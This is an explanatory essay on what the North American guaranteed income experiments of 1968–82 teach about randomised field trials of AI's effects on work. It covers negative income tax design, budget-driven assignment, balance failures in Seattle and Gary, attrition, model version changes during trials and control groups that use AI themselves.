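# What the guaranteed income experiments teach about field trials of AI's social effects

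## The income experiments and AI field trials: what each tests

Between 1968 and 1982 the United States and Canada ran five large experiments that guaranteed families an income. Four were in the United States, and the fifth, known as Mincome, was in the Canadian province of Manitoba. Economists wanted to know what families would do with the money, and above all how much less they would work. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, describe the five as the first large field experiments in economics to use randomisation, meaning that chance decided which families were offered payments. Researchers later used the same method to test job training, smaller school classes and welfare rules.

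Field trials of AI use the same method as the income experiments. Researchers typically give an AI tool to some workers, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. Using such a trial to predict how AI will change working life raises problems that the income experimenters met first, and economists have since measured many of them.

### How a negative income tax works

All five experiments paid families through a negative income tax. A family with no earnings receives a fixed sum, the guarantee. As the family earns more, the payment shrinks by a fixed share of each dollar earned:

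payment = G − tE

Here G is the guarantee, E is the family's earnings and t is the reduction rate, a number between 0 and 1. The payment reaches zero when E = G/t, which economists call the break-even point. Below that point, a family's earnings and payment add up to G + (1 − t)E, so the family keeps 1 − t of each extra dollar it earns. Moffitt's 1981 summary of the American results, *The negative income tax*, uses the same payment formula with all family income in place of earnings.

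Mincome offered every family in Dauphin, a farming town of about 10,000 people, the same plan. The guarantee was about $3,800 a year for a family of four, and the reduction rate was 50 percent. A family of four with no earnings received the full $3,800. If it earned $3,000, its payment fell by half that amount, to $2,300, and its total income was $5,300. Payments stopped at earnings of $3,800/0.5, or $7,600.

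Accounts differ on the size of Dauphin's guarantee. *The Town with No Poverty* (Forget, 2011) describes it as 60 percent of Canada's official low-income threshold, rising with the cost of living. The $3,800 figure comes from an unsigned web summary of Forget's research, also titled *The Town with No Poverty*. *Manitoba's Mincome experiment* (Tomchuk, 2022) gives $4,800, which would move the break-even point to $9,600. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) puts the guarantee at $19,500 in 2014 dollars, with payments ending at $39,000. Whichever figure is right, the break-even point is twice the guarantee.

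A payment of this kind gives people two reasons to work less. The guarantee makes time off easier to afford, which economists call the income effect. The reduction rate makes time off cheaper, which they call the substitution effect. At a rate of 50 percent, a worker who gives up an hour's work at $3 is only $1.50 poorer. To tell the two effects apart, the experimenters offered different families different plans. *The Work Response*, Burtless's 1986 survey of the four American trials, reports guarantees from 50 to 135 percent of the poverty line and, in most plans, reduction rates between 30 and 70 percent. Mason's *Clarifying the impacts of the Mincome experiment* (2017) describes seven treatment groups and one control group in Winnipeg, Mincome's main site. This variation allowed Moffitt to estimate that an extra $20 a week on the guarantee, in 1977 dollars, cut weekly work by 0.4 hours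 among husbands, 0.8 among wives and 1.8 among single mothers.

### The question, and the answer of the 1980s

*A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (Levine, Watts and colleagues, 2005) records what four of the original experimenters said about the American trials at a meeting in 2002. Robert Levine, who had worked at the federal anti-poverty agency that launched the trials, recalled that the main political obstacle to a negative income tax was the common belief that it would destroy the incentive to work. Harold Watts, an economist on the New Jersey trial, said that theory had already established that people would work less, but nobody knew how much less. The size of the reduction mattered because families whose earnings fell by as much as the payment would have no more money than before.

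The experimenters wanted to create differences in wages and unearned income themselves, rather than compare people who already had different amounts of each. Watts explained that nobody had imposed those existing differences from outside. A man with a private income may differ in many other ways from a man without one. The experimenters also began with the working poor and left people on welfare for later, because a trial can detect people leaving work only if they have jobs.

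The figures below for the American trials come from Burtless, and those for Mincome come mostly from Forget's *The MINCOME Project and Ontario's BIG Experiment*. Other writers give slightly different dates and counts. For example, Widerquist's *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s* lists 1,799 families in Gary and gives 1980 as the end of the Seattle-Denver payments.

| Experiment | Place | Years | Sample | Family types | Length of payments |
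| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | Cities in New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | Couples | 3 years |
| Rural | Iowa and North Carolina | 1969–73 | 809 | Couples 85%, single mothers 15% | 3 years |
| Gary | Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,780 | Couples 41%, single mothers 59% | 3 years |
| Seattle-Denver | Seattle and Denver | 1971–82 | 4,800 | Couples 61%, single mothers 39% | 3 years (71% of sample), 5 years (25%), 20 years (4%, cancelled early) |
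| Mincome | Winnipeg, Dauphin and other rural sites in Manitoba | 1974–79 | About 1,300 | Couples, single parents and single adults; in Dauphin also the elderly and disabled | 3 years |

Burtless averaged the results of the four American trials, weighting each by sample size, and later reviewers repeated his summary. Husbands in the treatment group reported working about 119 fewer hours a year than husbands in the control group, a fall of 7 percent. Wives reported 93 fewer hours and single mothers 133 fewer, both falls of 17 percent. (Widerquist's table gives Burtless's figure for single mothers as 7 percent, which does not match the original.) The percentage fall was larger for wives than for husbands, even though the fall in hours was smaller, because wives did much less paid work to begin with.

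Seattle-Denver, which had the most generous plans, carries more than half the weight in the average figures for couples. Husbands there cut their hours by 8.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent in New Jersey. The averages leave out Mincome because its governments shut it down before anyone had analysed the data, and the first major study of its effect on work came out in 1991.

Most of the reduction in hours worked came from people who took longer to find their next job or stayed out of work for a time. Few people responded by working a slightly shorter week. Moffitt concluded that a small number of men had responded strongly and most had not responded at all.

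Opinions differed on whether 7 and 17 percent were large numbers. According to Widerquist, most of the researchers found them encouraging. Burtless was less sure. In Seattle-Denver, couples in the treatment group received about $2,700 a year more in transfers than the control group, but their earnings fell by almost $1,800, so the programme spent about three dollars to make a poor couple one dollar better off. The figures are less certain than they looked in the 1980s, and Riddell and Riddell dispute several of them.

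### Random assignment and the effect of the offer

Suppose researchers compare families that receive an existing benefit with families that do not, and find that the first group works less. The benefit may have caused this, or the families who applied may have been those who had already lost jobs. Random assignment removes the second explanation. Researchers recruit families and draw lots to decide which will be offered the benefit. If there are enough families, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference in hours worked then comes from the offer or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance is likely to produce.

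Burtless sets out the calculation behind the published estimates:

Y = α + βT + γZ + δX + e

Y is the outcome, such as hours of work, and α is a constant. T is 1 for families in the treatment group and 0 for those in the control group. Z stands for the characteristics the researchers used to sort families before randomly assigning them, such as earlier income. X covers other characteristics, such as age and schooling, and e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The researchers want to estimate β, the average effect of the treatment.

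In its standard form, β compares everyone who received the offer, whether or not they used it, with everyone who did not receive it. Statisticians call this effect of the offer the intention-to-treat effect. A family whose earnings stayed above the break-even point drew no money but still belongs in the treatment group. If such families were dropped, the remaining treated families would be the ones that had earned little, and comparing them with the whole control group would make the payments look like the cause of their low earnings.

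The effect of the offer is usually smaller than the effect on users. If a share p of the treatment group uses a tool, and the offer changes nothing for the rest, the effect of the offer equals p times the average effect on users. For example, if a tool saves its users five hours a month and 60 percent of the staff offered it use it, the offer saves an average of three hours a month per person. An employer considering buying the tool for all staff would want to know the effect of the offer.

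Random assignment makes the groups comparable on the day of the draw. After that, four problems can arise:

- Attrition, the loss of data when participants leave or stop answering, biases the comparison if the people lost from one group differ from the people lost from the other.
- A trial of limited duration can produce a different response from a permanent policy, because people may hold back from changes that only a lasting income would justify, or may do the opposite and take time off while, as Watts put it, leisure is "on sale".
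- Effects on people outside the treatment group, such as a general rise in wages when many workers cut their hours at once, do not appear in a trial that treats a few scattered families.
- Self-reported outcomes mislead when one group has more reason to misreport than the other, and in the income experiments only the treatment group lost money by declaring its earnings.

### What an AI trial randomises

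The simplest AI trials randomise people. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues recruited 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. They gave some apprentices ChatGPT Pro accounts and had the others work without the internet. Everyone first completed the same baseline task, then three more, one from the apprenticeship curriculum and two designed to go beyond it. Access to AI roughly doubled scores, raising them by 26 to 44 percentage points depending on the task, and by 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum.

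Researchers can also randomise tasks. A programmer might list the jobs planned for the coming month, and the researchers would then randomly choose which ones the programmer may do with AI. Each participant's work with AI is compared with their own work without it, so a few people can supply a lot of data. The design cannot measure effects on careers or pay, because no participant goes without AI altogether. Researchers must also assume that what a person learns from AI on one task does not carry over to the next.

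Colleagues share files and copy each other's methods, so a worker in the control group may benefit from a teammate's AI tool. This is a reason to randomise whole teams. A trial can also study teamwork itself. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a field experiment on how AI affects collaboration, covering performance, the sharing of expertise and social engagement.

A company with many sites could randomise by branch, for example by installing an AI tool in twenty shops and not in another twenty. Researchers could then observe what managers change for a whole shop at once, such as rotas and the number of new hires.

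The largest practical unit is a town. Dauphin shows what this might look like, although officials chose it rather than selecting it at random. It was included partly because a lone family on a guaranteed income lives in an artificial situation. Calnitsky and Latner report that the researchers worried scattered families would be slow to cut their hours, since their friends would still be at work and their neighbours might resent it. An equivalent AI trial would give every employer and school in a town the same tools. It could detect changes in local hiring, wages and customs, but it would be expensive, and with only a few towns it is hard to separate the effect of the treatment from whatever else happened there that year.

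### Task output and social effects

Brosch and colleagues mainly measured task output, or how well people did an assigned task under the conditions of the trial. Social effects are a different kind of outcome and include whether people have jobs, what they earn, which skills they keep, how they get on with colleagues and family, and whom they trust.

How AI's effect on workers' abilities changes their jobs and pay depends on other people's decisions. If AI helps an apprentice do some of a junior engineer's work, the employer might promote the apprentice, hire one apprentice instead of two, or keep pay and staffing the same and expect more work. The test scores are consistent with all of these. Brosch and colleagues mention that AI might shift work between skill groups, but their experiment measures only the ability that would make such a shift possible.

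Skills are harder to classify, because a trial can test them straight away or much later. After each task the apprentices answered four comprehension questions without AI, and those who had used it for the task did no worse. Brosch and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study of high-school students, who did worse in unaided mathematics exams after using an unrestricted AI tutor. They also cite a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI helped junior lawyers most while they used it, but only senior lawyers did better without it afterwards. A comprehension test taken minutes after the task is weak evidence of what an apprentice will be able to do in two years.

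The income experimenters had an advantage here because they tracked hours of paid work, which are themselves a social effect, for years in people's ordinary lives. They gave less attention to everything else. Robinson Hollister, another of the experimenters at the 2002 meeting, said that most readers had ignored the findings on schooling, nutrition, birth weight and home ownership. The data on these subjects were also patchy. For example, the rural trial collected children's test scores but the New Jersey trial did not, so nobody can compare the two on that point.

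### Where the comparison between cash and AI is weak

The value of a cash payment changes little during a trial. Inflation reduces it, but Mincome raised its payments to keep pace. An AI model may change several times a year, sometimes without the user noticing. A two-year trial of "access to an AI assistant" would therefore test a series of different products, and the first version might be off the market before the results came out. Researchers could keep everyone in the treatment group on one version, but they would then be using an outdated tool while people outside the trial used newer ones.

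Control families could not get a negative income tax, but they could sometimes get a substitute. In January 1969, a few months after the first families had enrolled, New Jersey introduced a generous welfare programme for which most families in the experiment qualified. Much of the trial therefore compared one kind of support with another. The problem is worse in AI trials, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. If 80 percent of the treatment group and 30 percent of the control group use similar tools, the groups differ in use by only 50 percentage points, and a 10 percent gain among users will show up as a 5 percent difference between the groups. Brosch and colleagues avoided this by cutting off the control group's internet, which matched the conditions of the apprentices' own examinations. That is feasible for a few set tasks, but few employers would accept it for a year.

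Families on a guaranteed income chose their own response, within the limits of the jobs on offer. With AI at work, management often picks the tool, sets the rules for using it and decides what happens to any time saved. A trial inside one company therefore tests the software and that company's management together, and another company could see quite different effects on pay or staffing from the same software. Economists were also confident before the income experiments that a guaranteed income would reduce hours of work, and needed a trial only to measure the size of the reduction. They have no comparable agreement on whether a tool that doubles a worker's output will lead employers to want more such workers or fewer.

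Finally, AI trials are short. Most families in the income experiments received payments for three years, and some for five. The German apprentices completed four tasks, and the patent lawyers took part for three months. A trial of several weeks gives people enough time to learn how to use a tool, but it will usually end before the next pay round and well before an apprentice has settled into a first job. A longer trial would help, but the longer it runs, the more the model will change and the more people in the control group will find an AI tool of their own.

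## Randomised trials: were the groups alike when treatment began?

In a randomised trial, the two groups should differ only by chance when treatment begins. The income experiments did not fully achieve this, partly because the designers saved money by letting a family's income affect its chances of getting each plan. Analysts can correct for that, because the designers wrote down the rule they used. In Seattle and Gary, the experimenters also enrolled the treatment and control groups on different schedules while each city's main industry was in a slump, which is much harder to correct for. Researchers who hand out an AI tool in stages run a similar risk each time a new model comes out.

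### How the designers stretched their budgets

Under a negative income tax, the cost of observing a family depends on its earnings as well as its plan. One plan in Winnipeg guaranteed $5,800 a year and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned. A family with no earnings would cost the experiment $5,800 a year, and a family earning $8,000 would cost $1,800. The experimenters could therefore observe three families earning $8,000 for less than one with no earnings.

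In 1969 John Conlisk and Harold Watts published a method for spreading a fixed budget over families and plans, and the income experiments adopted it. Riddell and Riddell describe how it worked:

1. Interviewers surveyed families before the trial, and the designers estimated each family's normal income.
2. The designers sorted the families into cells. For couples they always used normal income, and some trials added race, location or the length of the payments.
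3. For each cell, the designers calculated how many families to put on each plan and how many in the control group, given the budget. Very poor families got few places on the generous plans.
4. Chance decided which families within the cell filled those places.

Winnipeg had only four cells for couples, one for each income band. Denver had five income bands, three racial groups and three payment lengths, which makes 45 possible cells.

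Families were randomised only within cells, so comparing all treated families with all control families can mislead. Suppose a trial has 100 poor families, who would each work 1,000 hours a year with or without payments, and 100 better-off families, who would each work 1,800. The designers treat 40 of the poor families and 80 of the better-off ones. Treated families will average 1,533 hours and control families 1,200, even though the payments had no effect. Comparing treated and control families within each income group correctly shows no difference.

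Analysts can make all these comparisons at once by giving every cell its own constant:

Y = α<sub>c</sub> + βT + e

Here α<sub>c</sub> is the average outcome of control families in cell c, and β is the effect of the offer. Early analysts often adjusted for income and race separately. That is not enough if the designers assigned an unusual share of families in one combination, such as poor Hispanic families, to treatment. Riddell and Riddell therefore include a constant for each combination.

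The same temptation could arise in an AI trial if the provider charges by use. Heavy users would cost more than light ones, so a designer short of money might give heavy users fewer places in the treatment group. Researchers can sort workers by skill or past use without biasing the plain difference between the groups, as long as they treat the same share of every cell.

### A simple comparison made complicated

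The New Jersey trial also excluded families whose income in the previous year was more than one and a half times the poverty line. Earnings are hours of work multiplied by the hourly wage, so the designers were selecting families partly on hours of work, the outcome they wanted to study.

Hausman and Wise (1976), in *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples*, showed that the earnings cut-off distorted the data. Most men with little schooling earned less than the cut-off and could join, but well-schooled men could join only if they earned unusually little for their education. In the sample, schooling therefore seemed to raise earnings by less than it really did. The distortion lasted into the trial because men who earned little one year tended to earn little the next. The correlation between the unexplained parts of a man's earnings before and during the trial was 0.86.

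Their correction assumed that the logarithm of earnings follows a bell curve. For each man they calculated

f(Y₁, Y₂) / Pr(Y₁ ≤ L)

where Y₁ and Y₂ are his earnings (in logarithms) before and during the trial, f is their joint probability density, and L is the cut-off for his family. Dividing by the probability of falling below the cut-off allows for the men whom the designers had turned away. A computer then searched for the parameter values that made the observed earnings most likely.

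For 276 white men, this procedure gave an estimated fall in earnings of 5.8 percent. Simply comparing the two groups gave almost the same answer. The average logarithm of earnings rose by 0.190 in the control group and 0.134 in the treatment group, a difference of 0.056, or about 5.6 percent. Hausman and Wise needed the complicated model mainly to estimate how men respond to wages and to unearned income, so that they could predict the effects of plans nobody had tried.

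In *Technical Problems in Social Experimentation*, Hausman and Wise (1985) objected to the whole approach. Economists run experiments to avoid relying on assumptions about bell curves, but this design required them. In theory, analysts could have estimated each plan's effect within each cell, but the cells held too few families. Hausman and Wise proposed choosing and assigning families at random, without regard to income.

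Hausman and Wise expected resistance to including higher earners, on grounds of cost and politics. Funders disliked guaranteeing an income to better-off families, even though such families would draw little money. Hausman and Wise replied that an extra family appeared to cost little compared with the fixed cost of running an experiment. If designers had to exclude higher earners, they could at least select on predicted income, which leaves out the luck and choices that make one person earn more than another with the same background. The equivalent for an AI trial that must limit entry is to select on something like length of service rather than recent output.

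### The slumps in Seattle and Gary

A balance test checks whether random assignment worked by comparing the two groups, within cells, on something measured before treatment began, such as earnings. The payments cannot have affected it, so any difference should be no larger than chance would produce. The original experimenters do not seem to have published such tests. Riddell and Riddell ran them for couples at five sites, comparing six characteristics of the wives and six of the husbands at each. With twelve comparisons per site, chance alone would produce about one difference per site that is statistically significant at the lenient 10 percent level.

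| Site | Differences before treatment (treatment group minus control group) | Significant at 10 percent, out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | Husbands' earnings −$159 a month; wives' earnings −$47 a month; wives' hours −6 a month; welfare receipt +4 to 5 percentage points for both | 5 |
| Gary | Husbands' employment +5.9 points; husbands' hours +1.9 a week; wives' welfare receipt −5.8 points | 3 |
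| Denver | Wives' welfare receipt +2.5 points | 1 |
| New Jersey | Husbands' hours −21 a quarter | 1 |
| Winnipeg | None | 0 |

In Seattle, the treatment group earned less than the control group before anyone had received a payment. The gap was about 40 percent of average earnings for husbands, who averaged $392 a month across the sample, and about 55 percent for wives, who averaged $86.

Riddell and Riddell think the enrolment dates may explain this. Boeing, Seattle's dominant employer, had come close to collapse, and unemployment in the city peaked at 14 percent in the spring and summer of 1971. The entire control group entered the experiment in December 1970, but half of the treatment group entered between August and October 1971, after the peak. Many treated families had therefore lived through the worst of the recession before their first payment, whereas the control families' pre-experiment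 period ended months earlier.

Treated husbands were about as likely to have a job as control husbands and worked similar hours, which fits this explanation poorly, because mass layoffs should have affected those figures too. Riddell and Riddell acknowledge that something else may also have gone wrong with the assignment.

Families in Gary entered the experiment between October 1970 and October 1971, and the steel industry began to collapse in June 1971. Press reports predicted 25,000 layoffs that year in a city of 175,000 people. The proportion of families who entered before June differed by 14 percentage points between the treatment and control groups. The treatment group started out better off, which would hide part of any fall in work, whereas the bias in Seattle would exaggerate the fall. The imbalance in Gary is also milder, with three differences where chance would produce about one.

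The effect of the imbalance on the results is hard to judge. The official 1983 report on Seattle-Denver estimated that wives' hours fell by 100 a year in Seattle and 103 in Denver, and husbands' hours by 123 and 150. The results for Seattle, where the groups were unbalanced, were thus close to those for Denver, where they were balanced. But this check is possible only because of the Denver trial, and agreement on hours doesn't show that Seattle's other results are reliable, such as the disputed rise in divorce, which appears only there. Riddell and Riddell drop both Seattle and Gary from their main analysis.

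Enrolling people gradually becomes a problem when treated and control families enter at different times. The New Jersey trial enrolled one city after another between August 1968 and October 1969, and Winnipeg's intake took about as long as Seattle's, but the New Jersey and Winnipeg trials both pass the tests.

### New Jersey's new welfare programme

Even when two groups start out alike, the alternatives open to the control group can change, as they did in New Jersey. The experiment's designers had chosen the state partly because it did not take part in the federal scheme that gave welfare to families with an unemployed father. In January 1969, New Jersey introduced a welfare programme that brought it into that scheme. Only the 155 families at the pilot site, Trenton, had enrolled in the experiment by the end of 1968.

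The experimenters responded by making each family choose every month between welfare and the experimental payment. Critics objected that husbands in the control group might work less now that they could claim welfare, which would shrink the difference between the groups. They also noted that many families on the least generous plans chose welfare over the payment, and that many of the poorest families had been assigned to these plans under the Conlisk-Watts method.

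The economist Irwin Garfinkel concluded in 1977 that the effects on work would have been much the same without the new programme. This is plausible because, according to Riddell and Riddell, New Jersey had already offered two-parent families a smaller state benefit, and it cut the new benefits substantially in July 1971. Riddell and Riddell also point out that the later Gary, Seattle-Denver and Mincome trials let families choose each month between welfare and the payment, as New Jersey had. Outside Trenton, therefore, the New Jersey trial, like its successors, measured the effect of adding a negative income tax to a welfare system that families could already use.

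### Staggered rollouts and model releases

Companies often introduce software a few teams at a time. Suppose everyone's output is rising by 1 percent a month, with or without the new tool, because staff are learning and their other software is improving. If a company measures its control group early in the rollout and its treatment group an average of six months later, a useless tool will appear to raise output by about 6 percent, and a tool that really raises it by 5 percent will appear to raise it by about 11 percent. A major model release between the two measurements would add a sudden jump to the trend, much as the Boeing recession added a sudden drop.

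The remedy is to enrol and measure both groups in the same weeks. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did this with 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested replies. Ni and colleagues observed both groups for four weeks before the assistant arrived and four weeks after. They compared the groups on 24 characteristics and found no significant differences. Alibaba kept the assistant from the control group until the day after the trial ended.

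Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9 percent. Many agents with access used it little, and 18 percent never used it. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect of use, by comparing the difference in outcomes with the difference in use that access had produced. They estimated that an agent who went from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat would take 27.6 percent less time to identify the problem.

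A model can also change partway through a trial. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, tested a new feature in a Google product that designs app screens from written requests. The feature made the system choose among several visual styles before writing any code. During the 54-day trial, Google replaced the models behind the product for everyone. Server errors in the control group then fell from 1.30 to 0.33 percent of tasks. Over the whole trial, the feature raised the error rate by only about 0.04 percentage points. A team that compared users with the feature after the model change to users without it before the change would have wrongly concluded that the feature prevented errors.

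Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake because both groups ran at the same time. They also reported separate results for the periods before and after the upgrade, leaving out the changeover days. They do not treat the fall in errors as a measure of the upgrade's effect, since traffic volume and the season had also changed.

A simultaneous control group solved the problem at Google because both groups received the new models. In a trial that compares workers with and without an AI tool, an upgrade reaches mainly the treatment group and becomes part of the treatment. Researchers can still split the results by date if they know when the model changed.

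Researchers may not know whether a provider has changed a model during a trial. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) used models that the provider offered without dated version numbers. The researchers recorded the dates of each run but could not rule out an unannounced update. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers gave AI shopping agents the same choices in early August and late September 2025. Two of the three models behaved almost identically both times. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept the same name but favoured products in the top row of the page significantly more strongly in September.

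Researchers can watch for such changes by sending the model a fixed set of prompts every day and comparing the answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used this method and detected within hours that a provider had restricted access to one of the models grading essays for the study. It also found that each of the five version updates it examined changed how severely the model marked. If an AI model grades the work in a trial, researchers should therefore use one version to grade all of it, or regrade the early work when the version changes.

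For questions that take longer to study, it may be better to start a new experiment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with software developers from February to June 2025, then began a new experiment in August with newer tools and a larger pool of developers (METR, 2026). Each experiment has its own control group from the same period, but the difference between their results is harder to interpret because the developers changed as well as the tools.

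### When the control group uses AI too

In AI trials run outside a supervised room, the control group often has access to AI too. Economists still usually describe AI trials as comparing AI with no AI. For example, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) defines the control group in such trials as workers who have no access to generative AI.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a trial that estimated how many people in the control group used AI. The researchers offered the treatment group an AI assistant, and 84 percent used it. In the control group, 31 percent left the web page during the task. The researchers checked these people for direct evidence of AI use and for sudden jumps in answer length like those of participants who had used the assistant. They concluded that about 13 percent of the control group had probably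 used AI. The groups therefore differed in AI use by about 71 percentage points.

With that gap, a 7 percent effect of the offer would mean an effect of about 10 percent (7/0.71) on people who used AI because of the offer, assuming that other chatbots are as useful as the assistant. The 13 percent figure is an estimate, and it probably leaves out anyone who slowly typed out an AI answer from a phone.

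Researchers can supervise participants more closely over short periods. In the trial reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), proctors watched for students using AI when their group was not allowed to, and all students were asked in an exit survey which tools they had used. The proctors' notes are probably the better evidence, because students who broke the rule had a reason to hide it.

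Forbidding AI can also create an unusual control group. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study, found that people's confidence in writing without AI varied a great deal with how much they normally used it. Habitual users lose a familiar tool when they work without AI, so a comparison of "AI" with "no AI" may measure both the benefit of having the tool and the disruption of losing it. The study suggests grouping participants by their usual AI use before assigning them to work with or without AI.

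*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises researchers to ask participants about their AI habits before randomisation, log actual use in both groups, and treat the effect of the offer as the main result. It also recommends fixing the model version, which suits a trial lasting a few days, but a dated log of versions is more practical over a year. Nobody has yet tested whether trials that follow these guidelines turn out better.

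In a long workplace trial, it makes sense to define the treatment as access to the employer's tool in addition to whatever staff already use, with a control group that has only the latter. The New Jersey trial ended up making this kind of comparison. The result of a workplace trial will depend on when it is run. If free chatbots improve, the control group will do better work, and the measured benefit of the employer's tool may shrink even though the tool is as good as before.

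## Randomised trials: who dropped out and who refused

Two groups that match at the start of a trial may differ by the end, because people move away, lose interest or stop answering questions. All the income experiments suffered from this attrition. Other people refuse to join a trial, or keep some of their work out of it, because they don't want to be assigned to one of the groups. Families in the control group of an income experiment gave up nothing they already had, but programmers in the control group of an AI trial may have to give up a tool they use every day. Such refusals have already spoiled one important study.

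### When missing people bias a result

Attrition always reduces precision. If half the participants drop out at random, the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move an estimate, rises by about 41 percent. The estimate is still right on average. In *The Importance of Sample Attrition in Life Cycle Labor Supply Estimation*, Ziliak and Kniesner (1996) contrast random attrition with attrition related to the outcome, which biases any estimate made from the people who stay.

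Suppose each group in an income trial has 100 families, of whom 50 earn $400 a month and 50 earn $1,000, and the payments have no effect on work. The high earners in the treatment group are above the break-even point and receive no money, so 20 of them stop answering. The treated families who remain earn $625 on average, compared with $700 in the control group, so the payments seem to have cut earnings by 11 percent.

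Now suppose that 20 low-earning families also leave the control group, perhaps because they moved away to look for work. Average earnings among the remaining control families rise to $775, and the apparent effect of the payments grows to 19 percent. Both groups have lost a fifth of their families, so a researcher who compared only the dropout rates would miss the bias. Conversely, a trial that loses 10 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other is unbiased if the families who leave each group resemble those who stay.

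*Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2026) reviews the literature and finds no consensus on how to test for attrition bias. It also shows that the most common test does not, in general, establish whether a trial's comparison is valid. Data from before the trial are more informative. In the example, the remaining treated and control families would have differed by $150 a month before anyone received a payment.

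### Half the sample in New Jersey

The New Jersey trial enrolled 1,357 families, but the official analysis of their work used only 693. According to Riddell and Riddell, a couple had to stay married throughout, answer the survey before enrolment, answer the twelfth and last quarterly interview, and miss no more than five interviews in total and no more than two in a row. The analysts also discarded the first two and last two quarters of data, because they reasoned that families would still be getting used to the payments in the first six months and might be preparing for their end in the last six.

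Most of the families missing from the official analysis had not dropped out. Widerquist, who starts from a lower count of 1,216 participants, reports that 983 remained at the end, a loss of 19 percent, while the official analysis left out 49 percent. Excluding couples who separated can also bias the comparison, even if everyone answers every interview. If the payments make some marriages last longer or end sooner, the couples still together in the treatment group will differ from those still together in the control group.

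Riddell and Riddell restored the excluded families and quarters, and used each person's answers for as long as they continued. This gave them 13,309 quarterly observations on 1,267 women. The official sample would have given them at most 5,544 observations, based on eight quarters for each of 693 wives.

| Outcome in New Jersey | Control group average | Effect of the offer | Percentage change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
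| Women's hours per quarter | 59.4 | −21.6 | −36% |
| Women's employment | 14.9% | −4.8 points | −32% |
| Men's hours per quarter | 438.9 | −10.8 | −2% |
| Men's employment | 87.4% | −0.7 points | Less than 1% |

Both results for women are statistically significant, but neither result for men is. Few of the women had jobs, so a fall of about five percentage points cut their employment by a third.

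The official analysis, as Burtless reports it, already estimated that wives worked 56 fewer hours a year, a fall of 25 percent. The reanalysis put the fall at 86 hours. Later reviewers read the official result as showing no effect because it was not statistically significant. The reanalysis estimate has a standard error of about 25 hours a year, and with that precision even a fall of 56 hours would have been significant. The gap of 30 hours between the two estimates is not much more than one standard error, so chance could explain it. The families restored in the reanalysis may have responded more strongly than the others, but a good part of the change in the conclusion came from having more data.

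The reanalysis could not recover the answers of people who actually left, so Riddell and Riddell tested whether leavers had differed from stayers before the payments began. In the quarter before the New Jersey trial, men who later left had worked about 33 fewer hours than men who stayed, which was statistically significant. Women who left had worked about 16 hours more than women who stayed, but that could be due to chance. The only significant difference in Winnipeg, at the lenient 10 percent level, was that men who left had been 4 percentage points less likely to have a job.

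This test pools the dropouts from both groups. It shows that the men who dropped out in New Jersey worked less than average, but not whether more of them came from the treatment group or the control group. The small effect on men's hours in New Jersey is therefore less certain than the large effect on women's.

### Correcting for dropout in Gary and Seattle-Denver

Researchers can also try to correct for attrition by modelling the decision to leave. Hausman and Wise did this for Gary in *Attrition Bias in Experimental and Panel Data* (1979). They worried about the workers in the first example above, whose wages were too high for them to receive any payment. If these workers left more often, the treatment group would lose people with an ability or desire to earn that no survey had measured.

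In outline, a model of this kind has two equations:

Y = α + βT + γX + e

S = a + bT + cX + u

Y is earnings, and T and X are again the treatment and measured characteristics. S is a person's inclination to stay in the trial, and researchers observe Y only when S is above zero. The term e is everything unmeasured that affects earnings, and u is everything unmeasured that affects staying. If e and u are unrelated, attrition only makes the estimates less precise. If they are related, the people who stay have unusually high or low earnings for their measured characteristics. When the treatment also changes how many people stay, so that b is not zero, this distortion differs between the groups and biases β, the effect of the offer.

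A computer estimates both equations together, usually assuming that e and u follow a joint bell curve. The simple version above also assumes that e and u are related in the same way in both groups, so it would miss a case in which high earners leave one group and low earners leave the other.

Ziliak and Kniesner point out that the correction did not change the estimated effect of the payments in Gary. They also cite a 1986 study by Philip Robins and Richard West, which found that a similar correction made no significant difference to the employment effect in Seattle-Denver. Hausman and Wise later wrote that their work on Gary suggested a simpler remedy, controlling for characteristics that the treatment cannot have changed. In the invented example, comparing high earners with each other and low earners with each other removes the bias completely.

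Ziliak and Kniesner found something similar in a long-running American household survey that lost 40 percent of its original sample between 1968 and 1981. They studied changes in each man's hours from year to year, which cancels out anything permanent about him, such as a lifelong taste for work. With this method, correcting for attrition made little difference. The method would not help if people left because of something new, such as losing a job.

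Ashenfelter and Plant (1990), in *Nonparametric Estimates of the Labor-Supply Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs*, were less reassured about the Seattle-Denver experiment. They used a simple weighting procedure, without modelling behaviour, to estimate how changes in work affected the payments families received. Random assignment should have made this straightforward, but the people who answered the surveys were not a random selection of those enrolled, and Ashenfelter and Plant concluded that this left the results ambiguous.

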